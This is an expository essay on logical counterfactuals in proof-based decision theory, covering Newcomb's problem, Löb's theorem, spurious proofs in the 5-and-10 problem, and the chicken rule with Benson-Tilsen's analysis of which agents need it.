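# Logical counterfactuals: how an agent could reject spurious proofs without a chicken rule

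## Agents that choose by proving what their actions lead to

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a logically settled fact, such as the output of a given program, were different. Its premise is logically impossible, unlike the premise of an ordinary counterfactual such as "if it had rained, the match would have stopped." People still reason this way, apparently with some success. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call such counterfactuals counterpossibles and give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. One can describe how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and the description would seem just as good after somebody had proved that P ≠ NP.

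Decision theory has to deal with logical counterfactuals once the agent is part of the world it is trying to influence. Textbook theories mostly place the agent outside that world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who chooses which buttons to press and watches what happens in the game. If an embedded agent is a deterministic program, it will take exactly one action. To compare that action with the alternatives, it has to ask what would happen if its own program returned something that it does not return.

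An agent can choose an action by looking for proofs about what each action leads to. This works surprisingly well in simple cases, but the agent can also reject a good action because of a valid proof that holds only because the agent rejects that action. The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. This rule fails in a decision problem called Troll Bridge.

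### Two programs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, described the basic set-up in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent is a program A() that returns an action, and the world is a program U() that calls A() and returns a payoff. A() can read the source code of both programs, including its own, because a standard trick called quining lets a program contain a description of its own code. Neither program involves chance, and A() has complete information about the world. The task is to write A() so that U() returns as much as possible, for many different U() that its programmer has not seen.

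Neither program takes any input, so the code of each already determines its output. An engineer's control problem normally includes a variable to set and a formula for how the outcome depends on it. Nesov points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) that the agent has no such variable, because it is trying to control programs without parameters. If A() returns 1, then "A() = 1" is a mathematical fact of the same kind as "7 × 8 = 56", and "what if I returned 2 instead?" is the same kind of question as "what if 7 × 8 were 54?".

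The agent can't avoid the question by working with probabilities. The probability of a payoff given an action is P(payoff and action) / P(action), which is 0/0 for an action that the agent is certain it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant make this point about agents that know their own behaviour, and A() has all the information it needs to work out its own.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Depending on the prediction, taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both pays $1,001,000 or $1,000.

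Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and the two main schools of decision theory answer it differently. Evidential decision theory values an action by its conditional expectation, the expected payoff after adding "I take this action" to the agent's beliefs. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause, holding fixed everything it cannot causally influence. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so the theory recommends taking both.

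People who take both boxes predictably end up poorer. Causal decision theorists reply, in the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality. That dispute is still open. For an agent that is a program, though, there is a third way to look at the problem, which is easiest to see with the world written out as code (1 stands for taking one box and 2 for taking both):

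```
U():
    opaque = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1: return opaque
    otherwise:  return opaque + 1,000
```

The program A() runs twice, once in the predictor's model of the agent and once when the agent chooses. The choice does not physically influence the prediction, but both are outputs of the same program, so it makes no sense to suppose that the program returns 2 in one place and 1 in the other. On this view, an agent compares actions by varying the statement "my program outputs a", along with all its consequences wherever the program runs. Soares and Fallenstein credit the idea to Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reached it independently. It is one of the main ideas behind updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates actions this way.

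A Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs illustrates the difference. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability p to the other program cooperating, so it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, and it defects whatever p is. A reasoner that varies the output of the shared program compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. The copies don't have to be perfect, since Soares and Fallenstein get a similar problem from an artificial agent whose programmers can predict its choices with 90% accuracy. However, varying the program's output requires an account of what it means to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't return.

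### Arithmetic as the agent's logic

Slepnev's agent chooses actions using proofs, so it needs a logic to prove things in. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA is about addition and multiplication, but logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so statements about what a program returns or what PA proves become statements of arithmetic. For any statement X, □X is the arithmetical statement that PA proves X, meaning that some number codes a PA proof of X.

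A logic is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound logic must be consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true, but a consistent logic can be unsound. For example, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore creates no contradiction, and the resulting system is consistent but unsound. PA itself is sound, as nearly everyone believes, though PA cannot prove this.

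The implication that PA uses is also weaker than the "if" of ordinary speech. "X → Y" means only that X is false or Y is true, so a false statement implies everything. For example, PA proves "2 + 2 = 5 → U() = 1,000,000" for any program U().

A conditional with a false antecedent is always true, which is harmless in arithmetic but can mislead a decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein consider a world with three actions, High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. Suppose we evaluate the program's options by searching for the best payoff that PA can prove for each. PA proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore also proves "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the search considers Med before High, it will name Med as the best action, even though High pays more.

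### Why proof search can work at all

Given that example, one might expect a program that evaluates its own options by proof to be hopeless. Here is the agent from Slepnev's post, slightly paraphrased:

```
A():
    look through all PA proofs up to length N for theorems
        of the form "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action a that goes with the largest u found
```

In Newcomb's problem the search finds "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000". Both have short proofs, which substitute 1 or 2 for A() in the code of U() and compute the result. Slepnev notes in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) that these proofs do not require looking at the code of A(). The agent compares the two numbers and takes one box.

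But A() returns 1, so "A() = 2" is false and "A() = 2 → U() = 5,000,000" is true. Why doesn't the agent find a proof of this and take both boxes? Suppose PA had a proof of "A() ≠ 2" comfortably shorter than N. A few more lines would then prove "A() = 2 → U() = u" for any u, including values far above any real payoff. The agent would find one of these proofs, conclude that 2 is the best choice, and return 2, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, then, the agent can't find such a proof of "A() ≠ 2", or of "A() ≠ 1" by the same argument.

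PA does prove "A() ≠ 2", since one can run A() to the end and write out the run as a proof. But that proof has to record the agent's entire search, so it is longer than any proof the search covers. The agent can treat both actions as open because its search doesn't reach the proof that one of them is impossible.

The agent can't use this argument to conclude that it will return 1 and so bring the trouble back, because the argument assumes that PA is sound, and PA does not prove its own soundness.

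The argument shows that the agent gets the payoff it expects from its chosen action, since choosing the action makes the "if" part of the theorem true, but the payoffs for the other actions may still be meaningless. A reader's comment under Slepnev's 2010 post gives an example: if the search finds "A() = 1 → U() = 5" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000", the agent will return 2 and get 1,000, but nothing follows about whether returning 1 would have brought 5. The protection also depends on how this agent searches. It collects every theorem up to the limit and takes the highest payoff among them, so a spurious theorem that gives too low a payoff does no harm as long as the search also finds the sensible one. An agent that acts on the first theorems it finds has no such safeguard.

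### Löb's theorem

The last piece of background is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. In a report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explains that the theorem matters to this field because it involves the same kind of self-reference that occurs when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

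The formula □P → P means "if PA proves P, then P is true". Anyone who trusts PA accepts this for every P, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves it only for those P that PA also proves. Taking "0 = 1" for P gives Gödel's result that if PA could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it would prove 0 = 1.

This proof follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. It uses three facts about □: if PA proves X, it also proves □X; PA proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y; and PA proves □X → □□X. Suppose that PA proves □P → P.

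1. By Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, there is a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → P). Roughly, S reads "if I am provable, then P".
2. From this, PA proves □S → □(□S → P), and hence □S → (□□S → □P).
3. PA also proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □P.
4. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □S → P.
5. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so PA has proved S, and therefore proves □S.
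6. From □S and step 4, PA proves P.

A small program shows how strange this is. Let B() search for a PA proof of "B() = 1", return 1 if it finds one, and return 0 otherwise. What does B() return? Two stories both hang together. Perhaps there is no proof, and B() returns 0. Or perhaps there is a proof, B() finds it and returns 1, and the proof was correct. Most people's first guess is 0, because B() would need a proof of what it is going to do before it does it, and nothing seems to get the process started. Now apply the theorem. Anyone who reads the code can see that if PA proves "B() = 1", then B() = 1, and PA can verify this too. So PA proves □(B() = 1) → B() = 1. By Löb's theorem PA proves B() = 1, and the program returns 1. (This B() searches without a length limit, but there are versions of the theorem for bounded proofs, and a large enough limit gives the same answer.)

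The outcome of this circular reasoning depends only on what the program does when it finds a proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and otherwise defects. Against a copy of itself, FairBot is in the same position as B(), and it cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Against a copy of itself, with a large enough limit on proof length, this program finds a proof that it will defect, and defects, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

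An agent that compares its actions by proof can contain the same circle, though less obviously. If it proves that an action leads to a bad outcome, it doesn't take that action. Every claim about what the action leads to is then vacuously true, including the claim that the outcome is bad. In the 5-and-10 problem, this is enough to make an agent that cares only about money take a $5 note and leave a $10 one on the table.

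## Spurious proofs and the 5-and-10 problem

A $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table. An agent can take one of them, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Obviously it should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two programs, which here look slightly different from theirs:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    look through all PA proofs up to length N for a theorem of the form
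        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10, and x is greater than y
    if there is one: return 5
    otherwise:       return 10
```

The world program U() returns whatever the agent returns. The agent takes the $10 by default, and takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 pays more. If N is large enough, the agent takes the $5, even though the $5 doesn't pay more.

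### The derivation

Let S be the statement "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)". In words, taking the $5 gives 5 and taking the $10 gives 0.

1. Suppose that PA proves S, and that the proof is short enough for the search to reach. S has the form that the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
2. U() then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. Since A() returns 5, "A() = 10" is false. A false statement implies everything, so the second half of S, "A() = 10 → U() = 0", is true as well.
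4. So if PA proves S, then S is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs and some elementary logic, and PA can carry it out too. PA therefore proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The search finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 leads to a low payoff, and it can prove this because it takes the $5.

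If the agent took the $10, U() would return 10, not 0, so S would be false. S is therefore true exactly when the agent takes the $5, and PA can verify this. So the agent's rule, "take the $5 if you can prove that it pays more", amounts to "take the $5 if you can prove that you will take the $5", as the forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out. This is the program B() from the discussion of Löb's theorem, with a 5 in place of the 1.

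Slepnev's agent was safe from spurious proofs because a proof that it would not take an action would have led it to take that action. Here, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 leads it not to take the $10, so nothing contradicts the proof.

### What depends on the agent's program

Why doesn't the same argument also show that the agent takes the $10? Let T be the mirror image of S: "taking the $10 gives 10, and taking the $5 gives 0". If PA proves T, doesn't the agent take the $10, which makes T true?

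Several readers raised this under *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by abramdemski and Garrabrant that covers the same ground. Two of them, Eigil Rischel and Gurkenglas, worked out that the agent's code treats the two notes differently. The agent has to find one proof to return 5, but to return 10 it has to find no proof that favours the $5. So to derive from a proof of T that the agent takes the $10, PA would also have to prove that there is no proof of S. S and T can't both be true, so PA doesn't prove both if it is consistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency, and the first line of the derivation therefore fails for T. If a programmer swapped the two notes in the agent's code, the argument would work for T instead, and the agent would take the $10 for an equally bad reason.

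The sensible theorem, "taking the $5 gives 5, and taking the $10 gives 10", follows from the code of U() in a few lines. The agent ignores this theorem because it is only looking for theorems in which taking the $5 gives more than taking the $10.

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), gives an earlier and more explicit example of this selectiveness in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem. In his example, the agent checks a proof supplied by another program, Q, rather than searching for one itself. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem in its own way. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. Q searches all possible proofs for a proof of one statement, X: "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5,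 and if it does anything else, it gets at most 5". If X is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and X is true. So X is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent takes action 1 on the basis of a valid proof. In a comment, Nesov compares Q to a motivated sceptic, since Q ignores the natural proofs and accepts only the spurious one.

What if the agent isn't so selective? Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" on this point, and consider an agent that stops at the first theorem comparing the two notes, whichever note it favours, and takes the better one. If this agent goes through proofs from shortest to longest, it finds the sensible theorem first and takes the $10. (That depends on U() being so simple, because in a more complicated world the spurious proof can be the shorter one.)

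For this agent, the first line of the derivation doesn't hold as written. A proof of S makes the agent take the $5 only if the search reaches it before any theorem that favours the $10, and PA would have to prove that this happens. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, writes out a similar derivation and marks the steps that go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds that proof". These steps can't always be valid, because one could then use them to prove that the agent takes the $10 as well, and PA would be inconsistent.

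Benson-Tilsen also describes agents for which the steps are valid. Each has an oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether PA proves a given statement, so proof length doesn't matter. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one that PA proves the action implies. It then takes the action with the highest kept payoff.

Suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $5 note and 0 first for the $10 note. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, it would also prove every implication of the form "if the agent takes the $10, its payoff is x", including the one with payoff 0. The agent would then keep 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and would take the $5. So a proof that the agent leaves the $10 would make it leave the $10. PA can prove this implication from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent leaves the $10.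 If we change only the order of the agent's list of payoffs, so that it tries 10 first for the $10 note, it keeps 10 and takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen shows that, in general, the agent's choice in this model depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it tries first for each action.

The derivation used □S, which means that PA has a proof of S of some length, but Demski and Garrabrant's agent only sees proofs within its length limit N. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem that covers this case. Write S(k) for the statement S about an agent that searches proofs of up to k characters. By the same reasoning as before, PA proves that for every k, if S(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then S(k) is true. Critch's theorem then implies that PA proves S(k) for every k above some threshold. Since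 S(k) is true only if the agent takes the $5, every agent with a limit above that threshold takes the $5.

An agent with a very small search limit finds nothing and takes the $10. So this agent does worse when it searches more, and Demski and Garrabrant stress that it can't correct the error by thinking longer.

### A true implication can be a bad guide

The proof of S is valid, and S is true given that the agent takes the $5. The mistake is to use the second half of S, "A() = 10 → U() = 0", to determine what the agent would get if it took the $10.

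We get a different answer to that question from the code of U(). If we replace A() with any program that returns 10, U() returns 10. The implication is true because A() doesn't return 10, a reason that has nothing to do with U(). As Benson-Tilsen puts it, the implication's truth does not come from any relationship between the world and agents that take this action.

This is why material implication, the weak "if" of arithmetic, can't serve as the counterfactual. When the agent doesn't take an action, every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff" is true, whatever the payoff. The agent therefore can't use these statements to compare the actions it doesn't take with the one it does.

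Requiring that an implication be provable, and not just true, is not enough. Once PA proves that the agent takes the $5, it also proves every implication of the form "if the agent takes the $10, then X". The agent acts on whichever of these its program looks for and its search finds, regardless of what the $10 note is worth.

A bad estimate of an action isn't always harmful. An agent that takes the $10 can prove that taking the $5 would give 0, and this theorem is just as spurious as S, but the agent still gets its $10. Demski and Garrabrant say something similar about people. Someone who knows that they will take the $10 may have an absurd idea of what would be going on if they took the $5, for example that they would have to be blind. They still see that the $5 is worse, and they are fine. The trouble starts when the absurd estimate concerns the better action. The agent then avoids that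 action, and may never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. (The same thing happens to agents that learn from experience and assign probabilities, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* notes.)

In this problem, the agent could look only at U() and ignore its own code. Benson-Tilsen notes that one could evaluate an action by considering what U() would return for any program that takes it, and that this gives correct answers whenever the payoff depends only on the action. He sticks with implications about A() because he wants to understand agents that can deduce that some other part of the world is a copy of them. In Newcomb's problem, the agent uses that deduction to conclude that the predictor's model will return whatever the agent returns. An agent that reasons about its own program handles copies correctly but is vulnerable to spurious proofs.

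People seem to manage both, though it is hard to say how. In a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, Ian Televan describes imagining the worse of two actions and its payoff without noticing that he would never take it, since he is determined to take the better one. Demski finds this plausible, and thinks the problem is to say formally how an agent should be selectively blind so that it reliably gets good results.

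### Objections to the use of Löb's theorem

The derivation needs "if PA proves it, then it is true" only for S, and it gets this from the agent's code. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* points out that a system that asserts its own soundness becomes inconsistent, but the derivation doesn't require PA to do this.

The agent's action depends on which proofs it finds, so in PA we can derive S from □S by working out what the agent does when it finds a proof of S. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers that Critch uses as an example, has no similarly easy route from "there is a proof" to "it is true", because finding a proof doesn't change the prime numbers.

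The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* makes a more serious objection. It argues that the first line of the derivation can be read in two ways. If the agent stops at the first comparison it can prove, the existence of a proof of S isn't enough to justify the line, because the search might reach a theorem favouring the $10 first, and the agent can't prove that this won't happen. If the agent looks only for S, the line is correct, but the agent can then only take the $5 or run forever, so it is not very interesting that it takes the $5.

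The objection holds for agents that stop at the first comparison, unless they know enough about their search order. cousin_it made the same point in 2012, when a commenter tried to construct a world that would mislead an agent that searches proofs in order of length. He replied that "If S is provable, then S" did not follow from the code, because the agent could find a different proof earlier.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent fits neither description. It looks for any theorem that gives taking the $5 a higher value than taking the $10, whatever the two values are. It takes the $5 even if it finds another such theorem before S, so the order of the search doesn't matter. Because the search has a limit and the $10 is the default, the agent can take the $10, and it does so if the limit is small. The first line of the derivation is therefore correct for this agent.

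The remaining objection is that the agent is contrived. Televan raises a version of this, asking why outputting 5 counts as a failure when the program doesn't compute which action is best, but outputs 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof. Demski replies that an agent design is supposed to do well, and this one takes the $5 when the $10 is better. He adds that somebody unfamiliar with spurious proofs could easily write such an agent, and that people once seriously proposed something like it. The bias could also come from the order of the search. Someone who builds a theorem prover normally thinks of the search as a way to find fixed theorems, and doesn't expect its order to affect which statements about the agent are true.

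These replies seem to show that the problem is worth taking seriously, but they don't show that every agent that acts on proofs will take the $5. A commenter under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* concedes that the failure is not inevitable and that one usually has to change the algorithm to produce it. The commenter treats the 5-and-10 problem as a test of decision procedures. The test is whether an agent that takes the $10 has a sensible picture of the situation in which it takes the $5, including its own reasoning there.

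### Would doubt or distrust help?

Real machines are never certain what they will do, since hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this uncertainty solves the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can go through the same derivation conditional on facing it. They also describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to be terrible, because it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. Its expectation about going right is therefore well-defined, but if this expectation is why the agent always goes left, something has gone wrong.

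Gurkenglas suggests a cleverer use of uncertainty. The agent chooses probabilities and always leaves an infinitesimal probability ε of taking the other note. Suppose it proved that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0. It would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and expect 5 − 5ε. But the $10 note is worth 10, so its actual expected payoff would be 5 + 5ε. The proof's conclusion would be false, so the circular reasoning behind the spurious proof fails.

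Garrabrant answers that this agent is more than uncertain, because it has to take the $10 some of the time. He also thinks the circular reasoning can return through the environment. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. A proof that the twin takes the $5 would make the $10 look worthless, even though the agent's own choice is open. Gurkenglas replies that the two have separate sources of randomness, so neither can prove that they will choose alike, and the exchange ends without agreement.

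A simpler reaction is that the agent should refuse to act on the proof, because a proof that it will take the $5 is not a reason to take it. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives an example in which an agent chooses between drinking coffee, which is worth 1, and a self-destructive act worth −100. The agent does the self-destructive act if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks the coffee. By Löb's theorem, it finds the proof and does the self-destructive act. This is plainly a bad rule when written out, and the agent in the 5-and-10 problem follows the same rule implicitly when it compares payoffs.

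So the reaction is sound advice for the agent's programmer, but the agent as written can't follow it. Its code fixes what it does when it finds a proof, and includes no step for deciding whether to trust the result. The agent also couldn't dismiss S as a mistake, because S is true. A programmer who wants the agent to ignore spurious proofs and act on sensible ones needs a way to tell them apart other than validity, since both are valid. However, the programmer can change how the agent responds to proofs about its own action. Nesov points out in the discussion under abramdemski and Garrabrant's post that a decision procedure doesn't have to do what it has proved it will do. It can do the opposite, which is the idea behind the chicken rule.

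## The chicken rule: how it works and what it assumes

Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. In a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov says he worked out the rule in April 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Later that year, Slepnev described a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much neater result there, which Slepnev's post presents.

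The name comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If PA proved that the agent won't take a given action, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists.

### The agent with an oracle

Slepnev's earlier agent searched all proofs up to length N. He disliked N because it is an arbitrary constant that nobody can derive from the world program. The new agent doesn't need a limit because it has a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent finds out whether PA proves a statement by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for a proof would ever stop.

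```
A():
    1. if PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a
    2. for each action a, find a payoff u such that
           PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
       (if some action has no such payoff, give up)
    3. return the action with the highest payoff found
```

In Newcomb's problem, with 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both, two lemmas show what this agent does.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000".

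Both follow from the code of U() alone, as they did for the earlier agent.

**Lemma 2.** If PA is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose PA proved "A() = 1 → U() = 42". By Lemma 1 it also proves "A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000". U() can't return both values, so PA proves "A() ≠ 1". The agent then returns 1 at step 1, so PA has proved something false. The same argument works for action 2.

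So the agent gets past step 1, finds 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, and takes one box.

The post originally said that a rival payoff would make PA inconsistent, and Slepnev changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. The difference depends on the order in which step 1 checks the actions. Suppose it checks action 1 first. If PA proves "A() ≠ 1", it also proves that this proof exists and, from the agent's code, that A() = 1 in that case, so PA is inconsistent. If PA proves "A() ≠ 2", the agent might still return 1, because PA might prove "A() ≠ 1" too. The lemma assumes soundness because similar reasoning then shows only that PA proves its own inconsistency, which a consistent but unsound system can do.

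PA can't prove what the new agent does by running it to the end, as it could for the earlier agent. To get past step 1, the new agent needs the oracle to report that certain statements are unprovable in PA, and PA can't prove that any statement is unprovable in PA. An inconsistent system proves everything, so such a proof would also prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Slepnev confirms in the comments that PA can't prove Lemma 2 either.

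Slepnev's main argument for the design is that the agent's choice is optimal in a clear sense. If PA proves a payoff for each action, the agent takes the one with the highest proved payoff, and no spurious payoffs distort the comparison. The agent also doesn't need to be told where its copies are. It acts the same even if somebody scrambles the code of U() so that the calls to A() are hard to recognise, as long as PA can prove that the scrambled program is equivalent to the original.

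### The 5-and-10 problem with the rule added

The agent without the rule took the $5 note because a proof of S, the statement that taking the $5 gives 5 and taking the $10 gives 0, made S true. Now suppose the agent follows the chicken rule and checks the $10 note first. If PA proves S, it proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0". It also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the code of U(). Together these give "A() ≠ 10", so the rule makes the agent take the $10 and U() returns 10, which contradicts S. Since a proof of S would now make S false, Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If PA is sound, the agent finds 5 for the $5 note and 10 for the $10 note, and takes the $10.

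The repair also works without an oracle, as long as the agent searches through slightly longer proofs about its own action than about payoffs. Suppose it searches for payoffs in proofs of up to N characters, and one of them shows that taking the $10 pays 0. A few more lines turn this into a proof of "A() ≠ 10". If the chicken rule's search is long enough to include those lines, the agent takes the $10. Because the search is finite, PA can prove "A() = 10" by tracing the agent's computation, so PA would be inconsistent. This version only requires assuming that PA is consistent.

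A LessWrong writer reached much the same design in 2023, starting from Rosser's trick, which logicians use to strengthen Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Nesov replied that it was the chicken rule. The same writer suggests, half as a joke, that people could follow the rule too. For example, someone might be deciding how to enjoy a park. If they conclude while still deliberating that they won't jump into the lake, they have to jump in. So they can't dismiss the lake by saying "I would never do that", and have to think about what jumping in would be like.

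One critic of the rule argues that spurious proofs can get around it. Imagine an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose. From scans of its brain, we might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving anything about its choice. If it chose 10, it would picture 10. So "it chooses 10" leads to a contradiction, from which we can prove any payoff, even though nobody has proved that the agent won't choose 10. This doesn't work against an agent with an oracle. The two facts about what the agent pictures imply that it doesn't choose 10, so PA proves this too, and the rule applies even if nobody has written the proof down. An agent with a limited search is vulnerable if it stops searching for proofs about its own action too early. The critic also has a broader complaint, that the rule removes one kind of contradiction but doesn't define what a counterfactual is, and this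 is harder to answer.

### Problems where some action has no provable payoff

Step 2 requires a provable payoff for every action. Slepnev calls a problem "fair" if it has easy proofs of this kind. Newcomb's problem is fair, and so is the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs. A Prisoner's Dilemma between different programs often isn't, because one program's payoff depends on what the other does, and PA may be unable to prove what that is. If it can't, the agent gives up.

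A reader suggested that the agent could instead assign a payoff of 0 to any action with no provable payoff. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but was reluctant to call the result optimal. He thought such cases came mostly from games between players that differ from each other, for which he had no good solution.

### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

Benson-Tilsen works out whether the proof-based agents described earlier need the chicken rule. These agents use an oracle, try the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order, and keep the first one that PA proves. He assumes that the payoff depends only on the action, and that PA can prove the true payoff of each action.

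If PA proves that such an agent won't take an action, the agent keeps the payoff it tried first for that action. Otherwise it keeps the true payoff.

Ignoring ties, say that action X dominates action Y if the true payoff of X and the payoff tried first for X are both higher than the payoff tried first for Y. The earlier argument about the two notes applies to any such pair. If the agent proved that it doesn't take Y, it would keep the payoff it tried first for Y. That payoff is lower than whatever it keeps for X, so it wouldn't take Y. By Löb's theorem, the agent never takes Y, even if Y is better. Trying 0 first for the $10 note let the $5 note dominate it, so the agent never took the $10.

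Benson-Tilsen calls an action safe if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. He proves that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it. One can therefore predict the agent's choice with a single pass through the list of actions, without searching for proofs.

The best action is safe if no worse action dominates it. But the programmer knows only which payoffs are possible, and so doesn't know which action is best. The problem is to order the agent's search so that it always takes the best action, whatever the true payoffs are.

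One solution is to make the agent try infinity first for every action, or the highest possible payoff if there is one. No true payoff is higher than that, so no action dominates any other, and the agent takes the best one. Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that this is the only solution. If the agent tries a lower payoff first for some action, another action's true payoff could be higher than the lowest of these first payoffs. That other action would then dominate the one with the lowest first payoff, and the agent would never take the dominated action, even if it paid far more than all the rest.

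Benson-Tilsen equates this search order with playing chicken. If PA proved that the agent won't take an action, it would also prove that the action pays infinity. The agent would record that payoff, then take an action whose recorded payoff was infinity. That action can't really pay infinity, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

He concludes that these agents can guarantee the best result only by playing chicken. But they are a narrow class of agents that know the order of their own search and keep a single payoff per action. The corollary also counts a search order as playing chicken, so it doesn't show that the program needs an explicit step to look for proofs about its own action.

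### Playing chicken without an explicit rule

Later versions of the agent drop that step. *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives the code of an agent for a world with two payoffs, which extends to any finite list:

```
A():
    for each possible payoff u, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u", return a
    return a default action
```

Suppose PA proved that this agent won't take some action. PA would then prove that the action brings every payoff on the list, including the best one. The agent would find this last theorem while still searching for proofs about the best payoff, and would take that action or another one for which PA also proves the best payoff. If PA is sound, the action it takes does bring that payoff. So PA can prove that the agent won't take some action only if the agent gets the best payoff anyway.

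Slepnev first wrote that this design makes spurious implications unprovable, but a reader found an exception. Suppose the payoffs are 5 and 10, and the agent checks the $10 note before the $5 note. PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the code of U(), and can also prove that the agent stops there and takes the $10. It therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the $5, and so also proves the spurious theorem that taking the $5 would bring 10. This theorem doesn't lower the agent's payoff. Slepnev agreed, and the corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best possible payoff or finds no spurious implications.

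This agent can therefore prove what it will do under some search orders, which the explicit rule never allows. If it checks the $5 note first, it still takes the $10, but PA can't prove that it will. The agent takes the $10 only because PA does not prove "A() = 5 → U() = 10", and PA can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA.

One advantage of this form is that provability logic, the logic of the □ operator, can describe the agent completely. In a world that pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for anything else, let P stand for "the agent takes action 1" and Q for "the payoff is 10". The world's code gives Q ↔ P. The agent takes action 1 exactly when PA proves that doing so brings 10, so P ↔ □(P → Q). Replacing Q with P gives P ↔ □(P → P). PA proves P → P because every statement implies itself, so the agent takes action 1.

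Most problems give more complicated equations, but a theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution whenever the agent's choice depends only on which statements are provable. The logic is also decidable, meaning a computer can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. An ordinary program can therefore work out what the agent with the oracle would do.

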